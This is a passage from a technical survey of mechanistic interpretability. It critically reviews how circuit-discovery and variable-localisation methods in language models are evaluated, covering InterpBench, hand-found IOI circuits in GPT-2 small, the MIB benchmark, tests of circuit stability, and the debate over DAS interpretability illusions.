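In the third model, the network approximates $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs. It has only 50 neurons, so each function uses several neurons and each neuron serves several functions. The first weight matrix should have one part for each function. The right answer for the second was less clear. Braun and colleagues thought it also had about 100 parts, as APD had found. The stochastic method found 50 pieces that are all needed together, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the whole matrix is one mechanism and that the earlier answer was wrong.

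They have some independent reasons for this. The new pieces reproduce the neurons' contributions more accurately, and they don't partly respond to a second input as some of APD's did. But here the researchers partly used the method under test to decide what the correct answer was, so the agreement is weaker evidence than the match with the columns of $W$.

The results also depend on the size of the penalty on causal importance. When Bushnaq and colleagues set it too low, one input switched on several pieces of the first matrix. When they set it too high, the second matrix split into about one piece per input, much like APD's result. They also used their knowledge of the task to group pieces from different layers into mechanisms. In the models with several layers, the results varied with the random start.

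### A network that learned shortest paths

The most recent test uses a network that learned its algorithm from data but whose solution theory had already predicted. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, trained a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points of a graph, to find the shortest distance from a starting point. The standard Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates each point's distance using

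$$d_v\leftarrow\min_{u}\{d_u+w_{u,v}\},$$

where $u$ runs over the neighbours of $v$ and $w_{u,v}$ is the length of the connection. If two neighbours are at distances 3 and 5 and their connections to $v$ have lengths 4 and 1, the new distance is $\min(7,6)=6$. Each of the network's two layers can carry out one such update.

Nerem and colleagues proved in 2025 that a suitably designed network must learn this algorithm if its training includes a penalty on the size of the weights and a small, carefully chosen set of graphs. They also predicted the smallest circuit, which has 10 parameters. After following this training procedure, He and colleagues looked for the circuit among 18,240 edges between individual neurons.

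They scored every edge in four ways: attribution from one gradient, attribution averaged over several gradients, the size of the weight, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight. Starting with the highest-scoring edges, they built the circuit from complete paths between input and output. All the scores except the loss gradient led to the predicted circuit.

Scores that take little compute were therefore enough here, and learning a mask could not have found a better circuit. Even weight size worked as a score, though it contains no information about how the network responds to any input. The penalty during training had probably already picked out most of the circuit by shrinking the weights the algorithm doesn't need. He and colleagues also found that this shrinking seemed to finish long after the network had learned to handle new graphs, so the same search might have been harder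 earlier in training. They point out that weight size can't separate the circuits of a network that performs several tasks, because a weight has the same size for every task.

### From planted mechanisms to language models

All these networks lack backup mechanisms like those in GPT-2 small, which make circuits in language models hard to identify. The training method behind InterpBench discourages backups because it penalises the network if swapping a variable changes the program's answer but not the network's. A backup that restored the original answer would therefore raise the loss. Without backups, the benchmark can't test whether learned masks find both of two interchangeable mechanisms, or which one they drop.

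The tests also count any difference from the planned circuit as an error. This is reasonable when the program is the only good description of the network, but even very small trained networks can have several valid circuits. A search that returned another equally faithful circuit would score lower, even though that circuit might be just as useful. The identity matrix is a mild example of this problem, because many pairs of rank-one pieces add up to it and only their sum can be judged right or wrong.

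Each InterpBench network also performs a single task, whereas a language model uses the same weights for many. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar, not a full validation. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small networks won't give faithful results in large ones. That doesn't quite follow, because a method may rely on a property of ordinary networks that constructed ones lack. InterpBench's unusually small gradients are plausibly one such difference. A failure on these networks is a good reason to distrust a method, but the failure has to be explained before anyone can conclude that the method would also fail on language models.

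## Comparisons with hand-found circuits and on a shared benchmark

An ordinary language model such as GPT-2 has no planted circuit to score a search against, so researchers need a substitute. At first they used circuits that other researchers had found by hand. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues built a shared benchmark, MIB, which mainly scores how closely a circuit's behaviour matches the full network's.

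### Two circuits worked out by hand

The most common comparison is with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They worked backwards from the output, at each stage looking for attention heads that influenced the ones they had already found. The circuit has 26 heads.

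| Heads | Number | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | 9 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
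| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to construct sentences that should confuse GPT-2 small. If the network works by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so both names occurred twice. The network then gave the wrong name the higher logit 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues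 concede that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) describe the second circuit used for comparison in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* They gave the GPT-2 small model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any number above 32 can complete. Early components in their circuit respond to the start year, and the last few MLPs raise the probability of later years. The same circuit is active on related tasks.

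Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads, so comparing their circuit with one that also includes MLPs can't show whether a search has found the right MLPs. MLPs do matter for the IOI task, since GPT-2 small could no longer do it when Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP after the first.

### Scoring a search against them

Conmy and colleagues used these circuits in 2023 to compare ACDC, their greedy algorithm, with two older methods: subnetwork probing, which learns masks, and a method that ranks attention heads by an importance score and keeps the highest-scoring ones. They changed both older methods to replace removed parts with counterfactual values, and trained the masks so that the masked network's output matched the full network's. Besides IOI and greater-than, they tested on completing Python documentation and on two small compiled programs.

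They treated the edges of the hand-found circuit as the right ones and scored each method by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). They drew the curve pessimistically between the settings they had tried, so a method gets no credit for untested settings. For example, if a strict setting finds 40% of the right edges and 1% of the wrong ones, and a looser setting finds 80% and 5%, the curve stays at 40% until the false positive rate reaches 5%.

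ACDC had the largest area on IOI, greater-than and one of the compiled programs. In one greater-than run it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which were in the hand-found circuit. They included all five types of component that Hanna and colleagues had described, but this result doesn't show how many of the hand-found edges ACDC missed.

The scores depended heavily on the settings:

- On the compiled programs, ACDC did poorly with counterfactual values but recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros.
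- On the documentation task, it did well when it used that task's own measure of success.
- On IOI, it did worse with the logit difference than with the KL divergence.

Conmy and colleagues conclude that ACDC is not robust.

Scoring by edges also disadvantaged subnetwork probing, as it did node masks on InterpBench. Conmy and colleagues ran a second comparison on components, which they considered fairer to the older methods. Bhaskar and colleagues later left the older mask methods out of their own tests, citing those methods' poor results.

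### Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning, which learns a mask for every edge, with ACDC and single-gradient attribution. For their main IOI task, they used 200 sentences to find the circuit and a separate 36,084 to test it. Earlier studies had usually tested a circuit on the same examples they used to find it.

Edge Pruning's advantage depended on the difficulty of the task. On a version of IOI with a single sentence template, and on a task about choosing "he" or "she", the methods were about equally faithful unless the circuits were very small. With 30 IOI templates, Edge Pruning needed only 1.2% of the edges to match the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. It was also clearly more faithful on greater-than. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges separately works well enough on simple tasks, where interactions between edges may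 matter less.

They then fixed the size at about 3.4% of the edges and varied the number of IOI sentences. The table shows the KL divergence from the full network. Guessing between the two names gives a value of 0.69.

| Method | 200 sentences | 400 sentences | 100,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-gradient attribution | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | Too slow to run |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

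Extra data helped Edge Pruning only slightly and didn't help attribution at all, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the gap. Edge Pruning has the advantage of directly minimising the quantity in the table, though it does so on different sentences.

Edge Pruning's overlap with the hand-found circuits was much less impressive. The hand-found circuits identify components but not all the edges between them, so Bhaskar and colleagues counted a component as found if the search kept any edge attached to it. By this measure, the area under the ROC curve was slightly larger for Edge Pruning than for ACDC on IOI and slightly smaller on greater-than. The two methods had almost the same overlap despite very different faithfulness, which suggests that overlap with a hand-found circuit is a poor guide to faithfulness. The measure is coarse, though, since a circuit with a thousand edges could touch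 all 144 heads in the model.

Bhaskar and colleagues recommend judging circuits by faithfulness instead. They also checked more directly whether their circuits reflect the full network, by removing each circuit edge separately from the full network and from the circuit and comparing the damage. Edges that mattered to the network also mattered to the circuit, and the damage in the two cases was almost proportional. Some edges mattered only in the circuit, perhaps because the full network had a backup that the search had dropped. The check covers only edges the search kept, so it can't reveal important edges the search missed.

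### How good is the yardstick?

Wang and colleagues tested their own IOI circuit, with mixed results. With everything outside it ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full network's logit difference. Every head in the circuit contributed, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. The circuit did worse on completeness, which requires the circuit and the network to respond alike when the same heads are removed from both. They found no problem when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads, but when they searched greedily for damaging sets, they found some that left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the full network's original value. These sets usually mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

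They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full network's, whereas the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size should therefore select the simpler circuit. The search would then appear to have missed at least ten of the 26 heads when scored against the hand-found circuit.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests of three properties: whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The synthetic circuits, which had been built into a model, met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. Since the synthetic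 results show that a correct circuit can pass, the tests are less likely to be the reason the other circuits fell short.

Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that existing faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. A score therefore partly reflects the researcher's choices, and two scores are comparable only if the researchers ablated in the same way.

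### A shared benchmark

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to remove this source of variation by fixing the tasks, the counterfactual inputs and the ablation for everyone. They chose two familiar tasks, IOI and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, and two that researchers had studied little or not at all. One consists of multiple-choice questions that contain their own answers, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The other is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (two billion) and Llama 3.1 (eight billion). A private test set guards against tuning to the public one, and its IOI examples use names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

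The first track compares ways of finding circuits. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges, and $f$ is its faithfulness ratio (0 for recovering nothing, 1 for matching the full network), the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1\big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, including those that outperform the network. The circuit–model distance (CMD) penalises any difference from the network, so the best value is 0. Averaging over circuit sizes avoids having to choose a single size at which to compare methods.

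It also means that large circuits dominate the score. If a method's circuits recover nothing until they include more than half the edges, joining the tested sizes with straight lines gives a distance of 0.75, the same as random circuits scored on IOI in GPT-2 small. If the circuits instead recover nothing with up to 2% of the edges but match the network perfectly from 5% upwards, the distance is about 0.03, as good as most of the leading methods in the table below. The score therefore depends little on circuits with 1% to 3% of the edges, where Edge Pruning had its clearest advantage.

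The table shows the distances for the three model-task pairs on which the researchers could run learned masks. The last column shows the area under the ROC curve for a network trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so higher is better.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
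| Attribution from one gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Attribution averaged between two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Attribution averaged between two sets of activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution and mask learning are the best approaches. Their evidence for attribution is broad, because averaged attribution also did well on most of the other pairs. They have less evidence for mask learning, which they tested with uniform gradient sampling, Li and Janson's mask search. This method needed too much memory for the larger models. It matched attribution on IOI but was clearly worse on multiple choice, perhaps because that task's roughly 110 training questions are too few for learning a separate mask for every edge.

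Patching each edge separately measures its effect exactly, but the method did very badly in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples because it is so slow, and they also note that separate effects may not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once. Learned masks account for these interactions, so it is surprising that they didn't perform best.

The benchmark also illustrates the problem that Miller and colleagues describe. All its final tests use counterfactual ablation. For IOI in GPT-2 small, single-gradient attribution had a distance of 0.03 when the search also used counterfactual values, but 0.29 with means and 0.30 with Li and Janson's optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the counterfactual search most closely resembles the test. On the known circuit, where the score depends on finding the right edges, counterfactual values did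 worst, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.78 for means and 0.77 for optimal constants. These differences are small, but there is no evidence here that the counterfactual search was better at finding the mechanism.

### Finding variables

MIB's second track compares methods for finding a variable in a model's activations. It scores them by interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of activation swaps that change the model's answer as a hypothesised algorithm predicts.

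For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the base question, with the letter D, and second in the source question, with the letter X. Replacing the base question's position with the source's should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base question, while replacing the letter should make it answer X. For addition, the variable is the carry. If the model is given 17 + 25 but the carry is taken from 30 + 47, which has none, it should answer 32 instead of 42.

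The methods are distributed alignment search (DAS), learned masks on individual neurons, learned masks on the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and swapping the whole activation vector. These are the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Masks on neurons | Masks on latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
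| Position of the answer | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Carried one | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS had the highest average for all four variables, partly because it learns its directions from the hypothesised algorithm, whereas the masks can only select from existing features. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper reference point for methods that find features without such supervision. The sparse autoencoder latents did no better than plain neurons, even though researchers train these autoencoders to get more meaningful units.

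The letter of the answer is easy to locate, because swapping the whole vector in the right layer already changes every answer as predicted. The position of the answer is a more informative target. No method convincingly located the carried 1 in addition, and in Gemma all the methods were at chance. These models may add without carrying, or they may store the carry in a form that a linear method can't isolate.

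### The 2025 shared task

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition that used MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two methods for finding variables.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing circuit methods. One entry averaged the edge scores from three kinds of attribution. Another used attribution scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning's masks, so that its slower search began near a good solution. A third averaged all four sets of scores. The table gives results for IOI in GPT-2 small, IOI in Qwen, and multiple choice in Qwen, in that order.

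| Method | Distance (lower is better) | Performance ratio (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution averaged between two inputs | 0.03, 0.02, 0.08 | 1.85, 1.63, 1.16 |
| Average of three attribution methods | 0.02, 0.02, 0.07 | 2.11, 1.88, 0.79 |
| Edge Pruning started from attribution | 0.03, 0.02, 0.07 | 2.37, 1.71, 1.16 |
| Average of all four | 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 | 2.43, 1.88, 1.19 |

Most of the improvement is in the performance ratio. Averaged over sizes, the circuits with a ratio of 2.43 favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the full network did. An average faithfulness of 2.43 implies an average distance from 1 of at least 1.43, so these can't be the circuits that scored a distance of 0.03. A method evidently has to select different edges for the two scores.

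Nikankin and colleagues changed how edges are selected. They noticed that some edges helped on some examples and hurt on others, so they removed edges whose effect changed sign when they resampled the data. They also fixed the proportion of edges chosen for a positive effect, and assembled the circuit with integer programming instead of a greedy procedure. Their distances were among the best on most tasks, but on multiple choice in Llama their distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for simple attribution. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner overall.

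In the variable track, Hirlimann and colleagues added non-linear functions to DAS. The simpler version passes the rotated features through a function that squashes large values, and the other adds a small MLP. On Llama, the simpler version raised average accuracy for a city's country from 58% to 70% and for its continent from 75% to 84%, but it didn't help with the carried 1. The MLP version did about as well on cities and raised accuracy for the position of a multiple-choice answer from 77% to 81%.

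Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible non-linear map can find a variable that the model doesn't contain, so these gains need further checks. But they describe the MLP as active only during training. If the scored swaps use only the learned rotation, the MLP can't be computing the variable during scoring, and the objection is weaker than it would be for a method that kept the MLP. The leaderboards for both tracks stayed open to new entries after the competition.

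### How much a circuit changes between samples

Benchmark tables usually give one number per method and don't show how much it would change if someone repeated the search on different examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for attribution methods in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Their tasks were IOI, greater-than, and choosing a verb that agrees with a singular or plural noun.

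They first looked at single edges in GPT-2 small. Even when they measured an edge's effect exactly, by patching it, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With single-gradient attribution, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over a dataset reduces this noise, but if the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 examples still has a standard error of 10% of the mean. An edge whose true score is within a few per cent of the cut-off could then easily be in the circuit for one such sample and out of it for the next.

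To see the effect on whole circuits, they changed the data in three ways and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The Jaccard index is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The third column converts this into the share of edges that two circuits of equal size would have in common, and the last column shows how often the circuits' answers differed from the full network's.

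| Change to the data | Jaccard index | Edges in common | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same dataset | 0.56 | 72% | 44% |
| Generating a new dataset | 0.79 | 88% | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 | 89% | 15% |

Resampling here means drawing examples at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, until the new dataset is the same size. On average, this leaves out about 37% of the original examples, a much larger change than the single altered example that Anani and colleagues' certified circuits could tolerate with their usual image settings.

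Resampling changed the circuits more than a completely new dataset did, which is odd because two new datasets of the same size should differ at least as much as two resamples. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise. The rows also cover slightly different tasks. Verb agreement had no paraphrases, and on that task circuits in one of the Llama models disagreed with the full network about three-quarters of the time. Leaving it out would lower the last figure in the table even if paraphrasing had no effect.

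The choice of method made even more difference than the data. On greater-than in the instruction-tuned Llama, two variants of averaged attribution returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges. The circuits shared only three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086, yet their answers differed from the full network's on 20% and 19% of inputs. On IOI, the circuits from two variants shared a single edge. This is less troubling because both circuits' answers differed from the network's on at least 69% of inputs, so neither is a credible explanation.

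All of this concerns attribution, but Méloux and colleagues argue that other methods face the same problem because they also combine evidence from a limited dataset and then decide whether to keep each edge. This is plausible for learned masks, but the study didn't test them. The closest evidence comes from Edge Pruning, where different random starts gave Jaccard indices of 0.5 to 0.7 with almost constant faithfulness.

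A method's faithfulness score can therefore be much more stable than the edges it selects, and a small lead on MIB is weak evidence that one method's edges are closer to the mechanism. The lead in faithfulness may also be unreliable. The private test set for multiple choice has only 50 questions, so the difference between 0.04 for the combined method and 0.05 for the best single attribution method could easily be chance. Learned masks scored 0.20, and their difference from 0.05 is less likely to be chance.

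Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating every search on at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8. Edge Pruning's circuits in GPT-2 small scored below 0.8 even when the data stayed the same.

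## Control experiments that try to break the result

Repeating a search on new samples shows whether its answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Control experiments test for this error by creating cases where there is nothing to find or where a false result should fail.

### Masks on untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so anything a search finds in it must come from the search. In 2021, Cao and colleagues used random networks as a control for subnetwork probing, which learns masks over BERT's weights and trains an output layer alongside them. They searched the pretrained BERT, a copy with random layers but the original word embeddings, and a copy in which everything was random. On the same three models, they also tested the usual probe, a small classifier trained on BERT's activations, and fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight.

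| Task | Method | Pretrained | Random layers | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging parts of speech | Masks | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | Small classifier | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| | Fine-tuning | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Parsing | Masks | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | Small classifier | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| | Fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Recognising names | Masks | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | Small classifier | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
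| | Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

Masks beat the classifier on pretrained BERT in all three tasks. Cao and colleagues also conclude that masks are less able to learn a task by themselves, but the table clearly supports this only for recognising names in the fully random network. In parsing, the two methods scored within three points of each other on both random networks. In tagging, masks scored slightly higher than the classifier on both.

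A score of 93 for tagging means little without the score for random layers, which is 87.5. Much of that 87.5 probably comes from the embeddings, since many words are nearly always the same part of speech. Pretraining the layers added 6 points for tagging, 33 for parsing and 20 for names. These differences are better evidence of what the layers learned than the raw scores are.

The surviving weights were concentrated in particular layers in pretrained BERT but spread evenly in the network with random layers. In pretrained BERT, the weights for tagging were in the lowest layers, those for parsing were higher, and those for recognising names were highest.

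Masks can do much more when there are enough random weights. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a search through Wide ResNet-50, an image classifier, with its weights left at their random starting values. The search found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 classifier but matched its accuracy on ImageNet. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) made the layers of a translation model by applying different masks to a single set of random weights. With pretrained embeddings, the model reached 98% of a trained transformer's score on one translation benchmark and 92% of a larger trained transformer's score on another.

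Choosing masks can be a way of training a network. Suppose 20 random paths connect the same two points. Keeping some and cutting the rest gives $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible total strengths, so one of them will probably be close to whatever strength the task needs.

These results apply most directly to masks on individual weights that are trained to give correct answers. A mask search over a few hundred heads has far fewer combinations to choose from. Edge Pruning is trained to reproduce the full network's output, including its mistakes, rather than to give correct answers. Running it on an untrained network would test how easily it can reproduce meaningless output, not whether it can create a skill the network lacks.

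### Maps that can align any algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a rotation of a network's activations, but a network may store its variables in a form that no rotation can isolate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the rotation $R$ becomes an arbitrary invertible map $\phi$. The swap is then

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(M\phi(h(s))+(I-M)\phi(h(b))\big),$$

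where $s$ is the source input, $b$ is the base input and $M$ selects the coordinates to copy. They proved that, under five assumptions, some map $\phi$ gives perfect agreement between any network and any algorithm for the task.

| Assumption | How realistic it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list is infinite | True of text and digital images |
| Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer | Almost certain for an untrained transformer with exact arithmetic |
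| At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible answer | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold in practice |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
| The network performs the task correctly | Usual for a network that someone wants to explain |

Such a map can work like a lookup table. In the matching task from the original DAS experiments, the answer is True if both pairs of objects match or neither does. Because every input has its own activation vector, a complicated enough map can recognise each input. It can then use one set of coordinates to encode whether the left pair matches, another to encode whether the right pair matches, and the rest to encode which input it was.

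A swap can now produce a combination that no real input has, such as "the left pair matches" together with the identity of an input whose left pair doesn't. The map can send this combination back to any unused activation vector, including one that makes the later layers give the required answer, so the network never has to compute whether the left pair matches. The last assumption is needed because some swaps change nothing, for example when the source and base are the same input, and the network then gives its ordinary answer.

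The proof doesn't show that gradient descent can find such a map from a limited number of examples, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map as a form of extreme overfitting. They therefore trained maps of different complexity and scored them on new examples. Their non-linear maps were reversible neural networks, in which each layer can be undone exactly.

On the matching task, a rotation worked much less well at the third layer than at the first, as in the original experiments. With a ten-layer non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer of the network, so the apparent location of the two variables had depended on the type of map. In an untrained network, the most complex map still reached more than 80% accuracy. But no map exceeded about 50% for an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, even though the theorem implies that a suitable map exists. Sutter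 and colleagues suggest that their maps were too small to represent it.

They also tested indirect object identification (IOI) in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times or in reverse. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy in untrained models of every size. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn the task, so the others had no successful behaviour to explain even after training.

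The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had almost perfect accuracy before, during and after this. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. A rotation was almost perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own. In this experiment, the rotation passed the control that the larger maps failed.

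This is a good reason to start with rotations, but it doesn't show that networks store everything in a form a rotation can find. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly. More complex maps would help to find them, but nobody has a principled rule for how complex is too complex. Researchers who train probes had the same problem, and one approach is to compare methods at equal complexity. Cao and colleagues did this by counting the bits needed to specify each probe. 72 bits were enough for their masks, while the classifier's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits.

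Researchers can also report the score on an untrained copy of the network beside the main result. The non-linear versions of DAS that did well in the 2025 shared task would be more convincing with this comparison.

### Directions the network never uses

A rotation can also produce a false result in a trained network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a swap can change the output through a route that is inactive in normal use.

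Suppose a layer has two activations, $x$ and $y$. The first, $x$, is 1 if a concept is present and −1 if it is absent, but the output depends only on $y$, which is 0 for every real input. The network therefore doesn't use the concept at this layer. Let the base be $(-1,0)$ and the source be $(1,0)$.

| Swapped from source to base | Resulting activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
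| $x$ | (1, 0) | 0 |
| $y$ | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The component along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | (0, 1) | 1 |

The difference between source and base is $(2,0)$, and its component along the diagonal is $(1,1)$. Adding this to the base gives $(0,1)$. Swapping the source and base gives $(0,-1)$, and the output is −1. The output now follows the concept, and DAS would give the diagonal a perfect score.

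Makelov and colleagues call $x$ a disconnected direction because changing it never affects the output. They call $y$ a dormant direction because it could affect the output but doesn't vary on real inputs. The diagonal varies with $x$ and affects the output through $y$.

They expect such combinations to be common in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations, or three-quarters, are disconnected.

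To look for a real case, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction for the positions of the names in IOI. The heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name are in layers 7 and 8, and the name movers are in layers 9 to 11. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little to the task. Makelov and colleagues searched both this MLP and the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much of the gap between the two names' logits each swap removed. At 100% the two logits are equal on average, and above 100% the wrong name's logit is higher on average.

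| What they swapped | Share of the gap removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

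If the network really uses a direction, removing the disconnected part of that direction should not change the effect of the swap. Removing it eliminated most of the effect in the MLP but little in the residual stream. The part removed from the residual stream was only approximately disconnected, since swapping it alone had an effect of 13.9%. The swap in the MLP also pushed the layer's output much further along the direction that the name movers respond to than real sentences do.

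Makelov and colleagues found the same effect when they swapped facts, such as the city where a landmark stands. They showed that a swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one change to the weights. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact in layers that didn't seem to store it. The edit could activate a dormant pathway instead of changing a stored fact.

### A reply from the developers of DAS

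Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they say that the test for disconnected parts can reject directions the network does use.

A toy network from Makelov and colleagues turns an input $x$ into the activations $(x,0,x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is therefore $x$, and the third activation carries it. The first is disconnected, since the output doesn't depend on it, and the second is dormant, since it is always 0. Copying the third activation from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the disconnected part of the third activation's direction leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$, and a swap with that vector changes the output only to 1.8. The third activation therefore looks suspicious by this test, even though it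 carries the output.

However, swapping along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and $(0,0.4,0.2)$ is shorter than that. Rescaling it to length 1 changes the result. The table also includes the misleading direction for comparison.

| Direction | Output from the whole direction | Disconnected part removed | The same, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), the activation that carries the input | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
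| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, disconnected plus dormant | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the test favours the wrong direction in this network, and with rescaling it can't tell the two directions apart. Wu and colleagues are right that failing the test doesn't prove a direction false. But the toy network has only one output, so only one direction remains once the disconnected ones are removed. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, and the test can distinguish many more directions there.

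Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Their own study of the Alpaca language model had found accuracies of around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a circuit often sends the same signal through several components, so a component that removes half the gap is significant even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. Both points are reasonable. A researcher using DAS would probably not have reported this direction as a success, but a search for partial effects might well have included it.

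The last disagreement is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues compare the toy network to the calculation $x-x+x$, in which either positive term can count as the one that copies the input. They think such directions are facts about how networks represent information. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its axes can make the two directions swap roles. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

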